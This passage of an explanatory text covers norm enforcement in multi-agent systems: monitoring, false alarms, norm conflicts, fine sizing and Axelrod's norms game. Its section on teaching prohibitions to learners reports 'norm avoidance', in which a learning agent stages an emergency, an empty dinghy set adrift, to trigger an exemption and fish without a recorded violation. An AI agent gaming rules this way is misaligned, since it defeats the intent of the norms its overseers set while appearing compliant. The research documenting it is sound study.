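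Shoham and Tennenholtz designed both laws by hand. They prove that finding a useful law automatically is much harder in general. To see why, suppose a boat has to make several crossings of a larger lake. Each crossing offers three narrow channels, and crossings can share a channel, with some using it eastward and others westward. A boat can use a channel safely only if the law forbids traffic in the opposite direction. The designer has to choose a direction for every channel so that each crossing has at least one usable channel.

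A direction that opens one crossing may close another, so the designer cannot choose each channel's direction separately. With 30 channels there are more than a billion combinations, and each further channel doubles the number. Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof uses the same kind of interdependent choices to show that any method for finding useful laws would also solve 3-SAT, a standard problem about making a logical formula true. Finding a useful law is therefore NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but no known method finds one in a reasonable time on every large problem.

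This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because a designer has to find the law only once, before the system starts. The problem also becomes tractable when agents have a simple enough structure. For example, a robot's state may consist of a few components, such as its location and arm position, with only a handful of laws affecting each.

If several laws are useful, the designer has to choose between them. Artikis and Pitt describe later work by Fitoussi and Tennenholtz on minimal laws, which forbid as little as possible and so leave agents the most freedom. Artikis and Pitt mainly criticize the whole approach for assuming that agents obey, since members of open systems may not. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge this and ask how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Under their first traffic law, a single robot that stops on the route will cause a collision, because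 the robots behind it have no sensors and must keep moving.

### What to observe, and who observes it

If agents can disobey a prohibition, a monitor has to infer violations from indirect evidence, because no instrument directly measures "A fished during the ban". On the lake, that evidence might be each boat's position signal, a camera at the harbour mouth and the weight of the fish landed. A program might infer that a boat moving at two knots over the breeding grounds for three hours is probably fishing. It then has to identify the boat, check the date and look for an exemption before it can report a violation.

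The object of a commitment is usually well placed to detect a violation, since it notices when a delivery fails to arrive. The agent that owes the delivery also has a reason to keep the receipt. Violations of a prohibition are harder to detect, because the act may take place far from the object and the violator has a reason to hide it. Singh's design for the ocean project makes this problem worse. The project's software blocks unauthorised acts where it can, and prohibitions cover acts outside its control, such as publishing shared data on an external website. The project has no records of its own for these acts, so it usually depends on an affected member to discover the violation and complain.

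The group on the lake could instead appoint a warden who collects all the evidence. This makes it easy to combine a position signal with a landing record, but if the warden's computer fails, nobody monitors the ban. The warden also learns a great deal about each owner's business. If the agents monitor one another, the failure of one does less damage, but they must share what they know. B may have seen A leave at night and D may have seen A land fish in the morning, but neither observation is enough by itself to establish a violation. Messages take time, so the group may identify the violation only after A has gone out again. An agent may also keep quiet about a partner or invent a sighting of a rival.

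Checking a prohibition takes more observation than checking a commitment. Someone can check the commitment to hand in a logbook by looking once, on 21 May, but has to watch A on all 50 days to be certain that A satisfied the ban. Continuous observation takes a lot of work, so the warden could instead patrol on randomly chosen days. These patrols are likely to catch habitual violators but will usually miss a boat that fishes only once. If the chance of a patrol is one in five each day, the warden goes out about ten times in the season. A boat that fishes once has a 20% chance of meeting a patrol, while a boat that fishes on ten days has an 89% chance of meeting at least one, because it escapes only if the warden stays ashore on all ten.

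Partial observation remains a problem even if someone is always watching. Suppose the group has only the camera at the harbour mouth. The camera records the same thing when A leaves to repair a buoy and returns as when A leaves to fish and returns with its catch below deck. More hours of recording would not help, because the difference is outside the camera's view. The group could pay for another source of evidence, such as inspecting catches at the jetty, or change the norm to forbid boats from leaving harbour at all. The camera would then be sufficient to enforce the new norm, but A could no longer repair the buoy. If the group does neither, an honest monitor must often conclude that it does not know whether A violated the ban.

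### Missed violations and false alarms

Suppose the group has grown to 20 boats. Over the 50 nights of the ban, this gives 1,000 boat-nights, each of which is one boat on one night. Boats go out fishing on 20 of them. A program that analyses position signals raises an alarm on 90% of the boat-nights with fishing and on 5% of those without. These would be the results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
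| The boat fished | 18 | 2 |
| The boat did not fish | 49 | 931 |

The program misses two violations, but 49 of its 67 alarms are false. An owner who receives an alarm has probably done nothing wrong, even though the program classifies 95% of boat-nights correctly. False alarms outnumber correct ones because violations are so rare.

As compliance improves, a larger share of alarms are false. If boats fished on only two of the 1,000 boat-nights, the program would still raise about 50 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 25 would be correct. A group whose members mostly obey therefore needs stronger evidence before acting on an alarm than a group whose members often disobey.

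The group could make the program less sensitive, but it would then miss more violations. It could also inspect each boat that sets off an alarm before making an accusation. Suppose an inspection at the jetty has the same error rates as the program and makes its errors independently. Inspecting the 67 boats that set off an alarm would confirm about 16 of the 18 real violations and wrongly confirm two or three of the 49 false alarms. The group would miss about four violations in total instead of two, but most of its accusations would be right, and it would have inspected 67 boats rather than 1,000.

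This calculation depends on the errors being independent. A boat that carries live fish from a farm across the lake moves slowly and has fish on board when it docks. Both tests would wrongly indicate fishing, so the inspection would add little.

### When norms conflict

Suppose B has a commitment to a laboratory to catch 20 fish in April for a study of the young stock, but the ban forbids B from fishing at any time that month. B can satisfy either norm but not both. Prohibitions alone rarely conflict, because a boat that stays in harbour complies with all of them. Once B also has commitments, doing nothing may violate one of them.

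A conflict can depend on timing. If B may catch the fish at any time from 1 March to 30 April, it can avoid the conflict by fishing in March. If it hasn't by the end of March, it faces the same choice as before. A program that looks for conflicts therefore has to compare the periods and conditions of the norms as well as the acts they concern.

Singh's method for designing organisations requires that nobody be prohibited from satisfying a commitment. A designer can apply this rule within one organisation, but an agent may belong to several whose designers have never met. *Detection and resolution of normative conflicts in multi-agent systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2017) is a 47-page survey of research on conflicts between norms.

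Designers of multi-agent systems can settle conflicts between norms with the priority rules that lawyers have long used for conflicts between laws. The norm from the higher authority may prevail, or the more recent norm, or the more specific one. The logic that Governatori and colleagues apply to the marina covers the first two. Later clauses can overrule earlier ones, and a ranking of rules can settle conflicts between clauses from different authorities. The ranking matters for the lease because the lease relies on general terms from a national water sports association.

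These rules can conflict. Suppose a national ministry banned all fishing in the breeding season in 2015, and in 2026 the lake's own council ordered B to catch 20 fish for research each April. B must stay in harbour if the higher authority takes priority, but must go out if the more specific or more recent norm does. If the ministry had issued its ban in 2027, recency would favour the ban instead. A system that uses more than one of these rules therefore has to rank them. Legal systems usually put authority first, which prevents a local council from cancelling a national ban by writing a narrower rule. But then B cannot catch the fish even if the ministry never had research in mind.

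Another solution is to narrow the scope of one norm. The ministry could exempt research catches of up to 20 fish, or the laboratory could accept fish caught in March. Both norms then stay in force, and B can satisfy them. But someone with the power to amend the norm has to agree, and every exemption makes monitoring harder. Footage from the camera at the harbour mouth does not show whether a trip is for research. The laboratory, as the object of B's commitment, can also release B from it, an option that ranking the norms does not provide.

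If B follows one norm, the group still has to decide whether B violated the other. Governatori and colleagues use a logic in which rules can have exceptions, because otherwise nobody could distinguish an exception from a violation. If the ban creates an exception to B's commitment, B has violated nothing. Singh's researcher who told the press about the algae bloom did commit a violation, which the organisation then excused. The difference between an exception and an excused violation matters to the laboratory if it is entitled to compensation whenever B violates the commitment.

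### Teaching prohibitions to a learner

An agent that can read a prohibition can check whether an action is allowed before taking it. A reinforcement learner learns only from its rewards, so designers usually teach it a prohibition by subtracting a penalty for each violation. Like a fine, the penalty fails whenever the agent gains more from the violation than it loses, so the designer would have to set the penalty high enough to outweigh the gain from any violation the agent might have the chance to commit.

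*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, presents π-NoCCHIO, a system that combines a learner with a component that reasons about explicit norms. Its norms have the same parts as those on the lake. One forbids a taxi from stopping if it is on the road, so being on the road is the antecedent and stopping is the consequent.

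In the system, advisers representing different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police, argue about whether a norm applies in each situation. One might argue that the taxi may stop because a passenger has collapsed, and another might reply that it is in a tunnel, where stopping is too dangerous. A judging component decides which arguments survive and whether the agent has violated a norm, and the learner uses the result to adjust its behaviour. People can inspect the arguments, which they can't do when only a penalty has shaped the learner's behaviour.

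π-NoCCHIO draws on two earlier systems that treat violations differently. AJAR, by Alcaraz and colleagues, turns a judgement of the agent's behaviour into a number and combines it with the reward for the task, so a large reward can still outweigh a bad judgement. A system by Neufeld gives compliance priority over reward. On the lake, a learner of this kind would first look for the actions with the fewest expected violations and consider the value of the catch only when choosing among them. It would stay in harbour during the ban whether the catch was worth 3 or 300.

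Alcaraz trained agents in several versions of a simulated taxi task and tracked their rewards and violations during training. These violations matter because the agents learn what the judge forbids partly by doing it. This is harmless in a simulation, but a boat that learned the same way on a real lake would catch breeding fish while training. The work Alcaraz leaves for the future includes formal guarantees of compliance and adaptation to more complex environments.

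The norms and the reasons that can suspend them also have to be explicit, and Alcaraz concedes that designers often have to write them by hand. The thesis therefore adds an algorithm that extracts these reasons from data. This reduces the work, but the agent's compliance then depends on whether the algorithm has found the right exceptions.

While developing the system, Alcaraz found a more troubling result. Agents can learn to get around norms without violating them, which the thesis calls norm avoidance. Suppose the ban on the lake is suspended for any boat that answers a distress call. A learner that prioritizes compliance could set an empty dinghy adrift, answer the call and fish on the way back. It would receive the full reward for the catch, and the judge would find no violation.

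Alcaraz compares several remedies in simulations that vary whether the agent or something else suspends the norm, and whether the agent could have reached its goal without the suspension. Some simulations add a second goal that the agent can reach only by passing through a situation that suspends the norm. An agent with a legitimate reason to be there is hard to distinguish from one that went there to escape the norm. A monitor on the lake would have the same difficulty, because it would record a distress call, a rescue trip and a catch that the exemption allowed.

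## The kinds, size and procedure of sanctions

Suppose A has fished during the ban and the other four agents are sure of it. B could refuse to lend nets to A, C could warn the boats on the far shore about A, and the group could fine A or lock up A's boat for a month. D might do nothing because A towed D home last winter.

In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016) classify sanctions and model how agents decide on them. They define a sanction as a reaction to the violation of a norm, or to compliance with it, that mainly aims to promote compliance. A boat that hits a rock while fishing illegally at night has not been sanctioned, because nobody reacted to the violation.

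Their examples come from an electricity network. John, Joseph and Mary are neighbours who can sell spare power from their solar panels to a broker. The broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) to sellers that supply at least 1,000 kWh in a month, and $0.02 to the rest. Before going on holiday, the three agree to sell together and contribute at least 350 kWh each. Mary's panel breaks down because she has not had it serviced, and the group misses the threshold. John and Joseph each get $7 for their 350 kWh instead of $17.50.

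### Six ways to describe a sanction

Nardin and colleagues describe each sanction along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance, enablement | A regulator bars a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days (incapacitation) |
| Issuer | Formal, informal | The regulator fines an energy provider 1 to 5% of its monthly profit (formal) |
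| Locus | Self-directed, other-directed | Mary blames herself for the breakdown (self-directed) |
| Mode | Direct, indirect | Joseph tells others that Mary is unreliable, and they may avoid her (indirect) |
| Polarity | Positive, negative | John and Mary thank Joseph for suggesting the joint sale (positive) |
| Discernability | Noticeable, unnoticeable | John trusts Mary less but does not tell her (unnoticeable) |

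Punishments and rewards give an agent a reason to comply, while the other three purposes concern what it is able to do. Incapacitation makes a violation impossible for a limited time, so it resembles temporary regimentation. Guidance teaches the agent how to comply, as when John advises Mary to have her panel serviced regularly. If Mary didn't know that panels need servicing, this advice would probably do more good than a fine. Enablement gives the agent more opportunity to comply, for example by allowing a broker with a good record to trade around the clock instead of eight hours a day.

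When Joseph warns another neighbour about Mary, the neighbour receives the sanction, but Mary is its target. She may then find fewer partners without knowing why. Joseph avoids retaliation this way, but Nardin and colleagues point out that a target cannot easily connect an unnoticed sanction with the act that caused it. The warning protects the neighbours more than it encourages Mary to service her panel, so it does not fit well with a definition of sanctions based on promoting compliance.

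Some of the categories are also hard to apply. Nardin and colleagues classify guilt as unnoticeable in one table and self-blame as noticeable in another. They leave experiments with people to future work, so the classification is more useful as a checklist of options than as evidence of which sanctions work.

### A norm or a reaction to one

Singh treats a sanction as a norm, so Chesapeake's threat of a poor rating for changing the firmware counts as a sanction even if Monterey never changes it. For Nardin and colleagues, a sanction occurs only when Chesapeake reacts. They would also count a scowl that nobody had threatened, which Singh's model leaves out.

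The two views are closer than they seem. The model in the 2016 paper, which Singh co-wrote, lists the sanctions that may follow each violation and separately records those that agents have applied. An entry in the list has much the same function as Singh's norm.

Both models also allow a party to withhold a sanction. In Singh's model, the sanction norm exposes Monterey to a poor rating from Chesapeake but does not oblige Chesapeake to give one. The norm is satisfied if Chesapeake gives the rating, and is neither satisfied nor violated if Chesapeake threatens the rating but does not give it.

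*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes two programming languages, NoA and NPL, that represent a sanction as an obligation on some agent to act. An agent that fails to sanction the violator therefore commits a violation itself.

Singh's sanctions are all penalties. According to Miotto Lopes, most legal philosophers until recently also held that sanctioning must have unwelcome consequences for its target and respond to a breach of duty. Miotto Lopes rejects this account using hypothetical cases. For designers of multi-agent systems, the distinction between announced and unannounced sanctions is more practical. A can take a published fine into account before it leaves harbour, but if no sanction has been announced, it can only guess how the others might react.

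### The sanctioning process

Nardin and colleagues divide the process into five tasks, which one agent can perform alone or several can share. In Mary's case, they might proceed as follows:

1. The detector observes behaviour and compares it with the norms. John and Joseph learn that the group has missed the threshold and trace the shortfall to Mary's panel.
2. The evaluator decides whether to apply a sanction, and which one. John has had good experiences with Mary and lets the matter pass. Joseph has no experience with her, so he considers what others usually do and decides to warn people about her.
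3. The executor applies the sanction. Joseph tells the neighbours that Mary is unreliable.
4. The controller records the sanction and monitors its effect. Joseph checks whether Mary still finds partners.
5. The legislator changes the norms or the list of sanctions. The neighbours could, for example, require everyone to have their panels serviced before a joint sale.

Formal sanctions often require different agents for different tasks. A judge may decide on a prison sentence, but the police have to carry it out. A household can detect a blackout immediately, whereas the regulator has to collect complaints, check them and work out whether the provider or the broker was responsible. Nardin and colleagues note that a customer who is sure to win a lawsuit may still not file one because the courts are too slow. Switching to another broker is a weaker sanction, but the customer can apply it at once.

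The model allows the written rules to differ from what agents do. On the lake, the rules might prescribe a fine for every unreported catch, while the records show that the warden has fined only one offender in three. The legislator could then either tell the warden to be stricter or change the rule to match the practice.

The controller's task is the hardest to do well. In the paper's example, Joseph considers his warning more effective if it keeps Mary from finding partners. This measures how much the warning hurt her, not whether she now services her panel, and if nobody works with her, she cannot show that she does. Under the model, the controller is also supposed to monitor the target's future behaviour, which would be a better test. Even then, Mary might service her panel because the breakdown cost her money, so a change in her behaviour would not prove that the warning caused it.

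### Excused violations

An evaluator can find that an agent violated a norm and still decide against a sanction, as in Singh's case of the researcher who told the press about an algae bloom. Singh also explains how such disclosures come to be prohibited. Monterey learns that Chesapeake has hired someone who was involved in a controversy over premature results, and at Monterey's request the two laboratories forbid members to publish joint results unilaterally. A member who violates such a rule may have to issue a public retraction or may lose their account with the ocean project. The researcher received neither sanction because the violation was necessary to protect public health.

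The excuse left the prohibition in force, so a colleague who leaked results to become famous could not rely on it. Singh contrasts this with amending the norm. If sponsors require researchers to disclose some data, the parties can permit those disclosures in advance. An amendment suits a recurring need that people can describe beforehand. An excuse can cover an emergency that nobody foresaw, but the researcher has to act before knowing whether the project will accept it, so a cautious one might keep quiet about the algae.

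An excuse may not protect an agent from informal sanctions. In Nardin and colleagues' story of the neighbours, John has to withdraw from a second joint sale the following year because his mother has had a heart attack, and he asks his friend George to replace him. Joseph and Mary agree that John was justified, but they may still decide not to include him again. Likewise, the ocean project could clear the researcher, but Monterey could still quietly stop sharing data with the researcher.

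### How large a fine must be

Suppose fish prices have risen fivefold since the agents agreed on the closure. If agent A goes out in the breeding season, it now catches fish worth 15, but each of the five agents, including A, later loses 5. A therefore gains *g* = 10 by going out. The group wants to set a fine *s* that makes A better off staying in harbour.

Let *p* be the probability that the group fines A if it fishes, and *q* the probability that it fines A by mistake if it stays in harbour. A's average results are then:

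```
A fishes:             g − ps
A stays in harbour:   −qs
```

A does better in harbour if −*qs* > *g* − *ps*. Adding *ps* to both sides gives the condition for compliance to pay:

```
(p − q)s > g
```

With *p* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.05, the fine must exceed 10 / (0.25 − 0.05) = 50. At exactly 50, A loses an average of 2.5 either way, because fishing brings in 10 but costs 12.5 in fines, while staying in harbour costs 2.5 in mistaken fines.

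If the group never fined anyone by mistake, any fine above 40 would be enough. Mistakes weaken deterrence because A may have to pay even if it obeys. If *q* rose to 0.15, the fine would have to exceed 100. If *q* were as high as *p*, no fine would work, because obeying would not make A less likely to pay.

Better monitoring allows a smaller fine. The program that analyses position signals detects 90% of violations and wrongly accuses 5% of innocent boats, so a fine of just under 12 would be enough. If the group fined only boats that also failed the inspection at the jetty, *p* would fall to 0.81 and *q* to 0.0025, and the fine would have to rise slightly, to about 12.4, to deter violations equally well. But the average loss to an honest boat would fall from about 0.6 to 0.03 a night.

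A fine of 50 may seem excessive for a trip that costs the other four agents a total of 20. On a retributive view, the fine should be 20 to match the harm, but A would then still go out. Nardin and colleagues cite experiments by Carlsmith, who concluded that people favour deterrence when they make laws but mainly follow retribution when they sentence someone. The group might therefore announce a fine of 50 and then charge A only 20, and if A expects this, the announcement will not deter it.

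The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The group knows how much a violation is worth to each agent. If B gains 30 from a trip because it has a larger boat, a fine of 60 deters A but not B, for which the fine would have to exceed 150.
- The agents know the probabilities and the fine, and decide by average results. If A believed that *p* was only 0.1, the fine would have to exceed 200. An agent that particularly fears large losses might stay in harbour for less.
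- Violators can pay and have to. An owner with assets of 30 loses no more from a fine of 500 than from one of 50. If A could escape half its fines by inventing an emergency, *p* would fall to 0.125 and the fine would have to exceed 133.
- The size of the fine does not affect the chance of detection. In practice, a larger fine gives A more reason to switch off its position signal.
- The fine does not change anything else that matters to the agents, such as guilt or reputation.

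Software agents can be designed to weigh violations in this way. Yan and colleagues describe a framework by Fagundes and others in which self-interested agents compare the expected value of obeying and violating a norm, given the penalty and the chance of detection. The last assumption may hold by design for such agents, but it can fail for people.

### When a fine becomes a price

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait if they were late. The researchers recorded late pick-ups for 20 weeks in 1998 and only observed for the first four. At the start of the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. They abolished it at the start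 of the seventeenth week. The other four centres served as a control group.

Late pick-ups at these six centres rose after the fine began and settled at almost twice their original level. They remained at about that level after the centres abolished the fine. The control group showed no such increase.

Teachers would almost always notice a late parent, so *p* was close to 1 and *q* close to 0, and the condition reduces to *s* > *g*. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, so many parents may have valued the extra time at more than the 10-shekel fine. This could explain why the fine failed to stop late pick-ups, but not why they increased. If the other incentives stayed the same, a small fine should have reduced late pick-ups slightly or had no effect.

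The paper's title refers to the interpretation that the fine turned a norm into a price. Before the fine, a teacher who waited was doing the parents a favour, and considerate parents tried not to take advantage of it. Afterwards, parents could regard the waiting as a service they paid for. Suppose coming late saves a parent time worth 12 shekels but causes guilt that the parent would pay 15 shekels to avoid. Without a fine, this parent comes on time. If paying a 10-shekel fine removes the guilt, the parent comes late and is 2 shekels better off.

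This reading can also explain why parents kept coming late after the fine ended. If they had begun to see the waiting as a service, abolishing the fine made the service free without restoring their old sense of obligation.

Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that does not involve guilt. Parents may not have known what the centre would do if they were often late, and some may have feared that it would exclude their child. They would have inferred from the small fine that the consequences were mild, and would have remembered this after the fine ended. Counts of late pick-ups cannot distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the fine cost parents money and also gave them information about the norm.

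Only six centres in the experiment charged a fine, all in one city and for the same small amount. The experiment shows that the formula can fail when a fine is small, but not that a fine of 200 shekels would also have increased late pick-ups.

Agents can try to keep a fine from looking like a price by making clear that the violator has broken a norm. Nardin and colleagues describe a simulation by Andrighetto and Villatoro that compared two penalties. One only imposed a cost, while the other also signalled that a norm existed and that agents should respect it. The second produced more compliance, but in a simulation this advantage depends on how strongly the designers make agents respond to the signal.

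### Revising sanctions while the system runs

A group that doesn't know what a violation is worth can start with a fine and adjust it. *Adaptive deterrence sanctions in a normative framework* (2009), by Cardoso and Oliveira, presents a mechanism that adapts fines to the agents in the system. Nardin and colleagues explain that a central authority raises the fine when the number of violations is above a threshold and lowers it when the number is below. On the lake, the authority could raise the fine by 10 after every season with more than five violations. The fine might eventually deter A without anyone having measured *g*, *p* or *q*.

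This method depends on an accurate count. The monitoring program for 20 boats raised 67 alarms in a season with only 20 boat-nights of fishing. An authority that counted alarms would keep raising the fine in response to false ones, and honest owners would pay much of it. The method also assumes that a larger fine reduces violations. An authority that introduced the fine at the day-care centres would have seen late pick-ups rise, and might have increased the fine until it worked. If it had instead abolished the fine as a failure, it would have left the centres worse off than before the fine was introduced.

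Reducing violations doesn't always improve the system. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz give the example of a 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit needs at least 40. The designer could relax the norm by raising the limit to 20 km/h or applying it only in heavy traffic. Cutting the fine to €5 would also help, because more drivers would break the limit.

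Reducing the fine is a crude solution because it rewards drivers who ignore the norm and delays those who respect it. Raising the speed limit removes the conflict for everyone. A lower fine makes more sense when only some agents, such as drivers in a hurry, benefit from violations and the designer cannot identify them in advance.

The same researchers automated this kind of adjustment in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). Their program uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. From records of the running system, the program learns how obeying or violating each norm relates to achieving the system's objectives. It combines this with an estimate of the agents' preferences to decide which sanctions to change. On the road with the 15 km/h limit, such a program could reduce the fine after finding that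 cars meet the 35-minute target only when they violate the norm.

The program quickly found the best revisions in a traffic simulator. It estimates the agents' preferences by assuming that the agents are rational, so it might make poor predictions about people like the parents in Haifa. Agents also have to learn of each change before it can affect their decisions. If the group raises the fine on Monday and A hears of it on Friday, A's behaviour before Friday can't show whether the new fine works.

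### Choosing a sanction in NPL(s)

A group can also vary the kind of sanction according to the circumstances. Yan and colleagues extended NPL, the language that represents sanctions as obligations, so that programmers can write sanctions separately from the norms they support. In the new language, NPL(s), a norm lists the sanction rules to check if an agent fulfills or fails to fulfill an obligation. Each rule has its own condition. For example, the commitment to report catches on the lake could look like this:

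```
norm report: landed(A,Catch)
  -> obligation(A, true, reported(A,Catch), '60 minutes')
  if unfulfilled: warn(A), cut(A).

sanction-rule warn(A): failures(A,N) & N < 3
  -> sanction(A, warning).

sanction-rule cut(A): failures(A,N) & N > 2 & not emergency(A)
  -> sanction(A, smaller_quota).
```

An agent that lands a catch has 60 minutes to report it. It gets a warning for each of its first two failures and a smaller quota from the third onward. An emergency excuses an agent from the quota cut. The group can change these conditions without rewriting the norm, and can use the same sanction rules for other norms.

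Each agent can carry its own set of norms and sanction rules, together with a program that interprets them. The interpreter adds any resulting sanction to the agent's beliefs, which can trigger a plan for carrying it out. One agent's rules might prescribe a warning where another's prescribe a complaint to the group, and two agents with the same rules can have different plans. Agents can therefore choose how to respond to a violation, but they do so through conditions and plans that someone has programmed.

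Yan and colleagues applied NPL(s) to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt and other liquids. One agent controls the valve, another controls the filling station, and a third assigns orders for the whole plant. If bottles contain the wrong amount and the station agent's opinion of the valve agent falls below a threshold, the station agent tells the valve agent to correct its flow estimate. After three violations in a row, it instructs the valve to clean itself. After five, the plant agent can stop assigning orders to the station or call a technician.

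Most of these measures work by repairing the equipment or keeping a faulty station out of use, although the paper describes them all as negative sanctions, intended to punish misbehaviour. A larger fine would not make a clogged valve fill bottles more accurately, so the formula for fines is irrelevant here.

Yan and colleagues describe how they implemented the system but report no measurements of whether it fills bottles more accurately. They leave testing at the real plant to future work. They also omit two of the five tasks in the process model, so no agent checks whether the sanctions work or revises the rules.

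They also assume that agents carry out the sanctions they are supposed to apply. NPL(s) can turn this assumption into a norm. In another example from the paper, an agent, Alice, misses a deadline and incurs a fine, which Bob must apply within two seconds. If he doesn't, another rule prescribes his removal from the system. But the interpreter only records that Bob should be removed, and some other agent or the environment has to remove him.

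## Why an agent would sanction another at its own cost

Any agent that removes Bob bears the cost of doing so. Sanctions on the lake can be costly too. Suppose B can keep A in harbour by refusing to lend it nets. Refusing costs B 2, because A stops lending B its winch in return. Each trip A makes in the breeding season costs every agent 1.

If the refusal prevents one trip, B saves 1 and loses 2, so it is 1 worse off. C, D and E save 1 each and lose nothing. Together the four agents save 4 and lose 2, but none of them saves enough to act alone.

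If the refusal prevents three trips, B gains 3 − 2 = 1 and would rather act than let A fish. But if C acted instead, B would gain 3 and lose nothing. All four have a reason to wait for someone else to act, and A can fish while they wait.

This free riding on enforcement is also called a second-order dilemma, because the sanction that would solve the first social dilemma creates another among the agents that could apply it.

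### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Twenty agents repeatedly get a chance to defect, which means taking an action that benefits them and harms everyone else. Agents that see a defection can punish it. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation with Axelrod's payoffs:

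| Event | Acting agent | Others |
|---|---|---|
| An agent defects | Gains 3 | Each of the other 19 loses 1 |
| A witness punishes the defector | Loses 2 | The defector loses 9 |

Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. When an agent has an opportunity to defect, the program draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given agent will see the defection. The agent knows *S* and defects if *S* is lower than its boldness. Vengefulness is the probability that an agent punishes a defection it has seen.

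Suppose *S* is 0.5 and every agent has a vengefulness of 1. A defector can expect 9.5 witnesses, who each take 9 from it, so it loses 85.5 to gain 3. An agent gains from defecting only if 19 × *S* × 9 is less than 3, which means *S* must be below 1/57, or about 0.018. Defections would therefore be very rare in a fully vengeful population.

The witnesses have no reason to stay vengeful, though. By the time a witness decides whether to punish, it has already lost 1 from the defection, and it loses another 2 if it punishes. An agent with a vengefulness of 0 is protected just as well by the other agents' threats and doesn't lose the 2.

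In the simulation, this advantage changes the population over time. After every four rounds, agents with payoffs well above the average leave two copies, those well below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change a trait. Lenient agents tend to do better, so vengefulness declines. Once it is low enough, bold agents do better too.

Galan and Izquierdo note that, as an exception, a witness that punishes a single defector can improve its relative position, since it loses 2 and the defector loses 9. But in a bold population, a vengeful agent punishes many defectors and loses 2 each time, while each defector bears only its own punishment.

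Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations each and got three quite different outcomes, but he still concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed his conclusion with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

### Punishing agents that fail to punish

Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm that requires agents to sanction those who fail to sanction violations. If a witness does not sanction a defection, each of the 18 remaining agents has the same chance *S* of noticing. An agent that notices can give up 2 points to make the witness lose 9.

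If everyone is fully vengeful, a lenient witness now loses an average of 18 × *S* × 9 = 162*S*. With *S* at 0.5, the witness loses 81, compared with 2 for punishing the defector. Punishing brings the smaller loss whenever *S* is above 1/81, or about 0.012.

Punishing a lenient witness also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so the metanorm seems to need another norm to enforce it, and that norm another. Axelrod's model avoids this endless series by using the same trait for both kinds of punishment, so an agent that often punishes defectors also often punishes lenient witnesses. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without this link, because agents could then obey it and leave enforcement to others.

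In all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm, the agents established the norm within 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo got almost the same result after 100 generations in their 1,000 runs, but the norm usually collapsed when they let the simulation continue.

It collapses because it has been so effective at deterring defection. Agents multiply according to their scores relative to the others. A defector moves 4 ahead, since it gains 3 and the others lose 1 each. If every witness punishes, the defector loses an average of 171*S* and each of the others loses an average of 2*S*, so the defector falls back by 169*S* relative to them. The gain and the loss cancel when *S* is 4/169, or about 0.024, so boldness settles there, and the few remaining defections are ones that hardly anyone can see.

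A witness to such a defection can usually ignore it without anyone noticing. If *S* is 0.01, a lenient agent loses 1.62 on average, less than the 2 it would lose by punishing. Lenient agents then gain an advantage, and leniency becomes safer as their number grows. Vengefulness can also decline by chance during periods without defections, when it has no effect on payoffs. By the time an agent defects again, too few others may be willing to punish it.

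Galan and Izquierdo also changed details that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily:

- When they cut the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1%, the norm collapsed sooner and recovered less often.
- When they divided both payoffs for punishing a lenient witness by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider these payoffs more realistic, since people who grumble at a latecomer seldom grumble at colleagues who keep quiet.
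- When they changed how successful agents multiply, the results varied considerably. If the program repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the more successful one, the norm almost always collapsed in the long run.
- When they raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the agents kept the norm in almost all runs.

The last result has the same cause as the collapse. With a larger temptation, boldness settles at 11/169, or about 0.065. Agents defect more visibly, so witnesses that do nothing are more likely to be caught, which keeps vengefulness high.

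Axelrod's punishments were also very large compared with the temptation. In one round, an agent could gain 3 by defecting but lose up to 171 for it, and could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. The metanorm can therefore sustain enforcement, but only under fairly narrow conditions. On the lake, the agents would have to find out that B saw A fishing and did nothing, which is harder than finding out that A fished.

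### Costly punishment among people

Economists use the public goods game to study the same problem in people. In a common version, four players receive 20 tokens each per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 per token, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Without punishment, people typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less and less.

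In the version with punishment, players see what the others contributed and can pay 1 token to take 3 from someone. Contributing nothing instead of all 20 tokens saves a player 12. The others can make free riding unprofitable by spending 5 tokens between them, which takes 15 from the free rider.

If the same four people play together for many rounds, a player can profit from punishing. A player who spends 5 tokens to punish a free rider gets 8 back if the free rider responds by contributing 20 in the next round. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter removed this motive in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002) by regrouping the participants every round so that no two people met twice. Participants still paid to punish free riders, even though any improvement in the free riders' behaviour could benefit only strangers.

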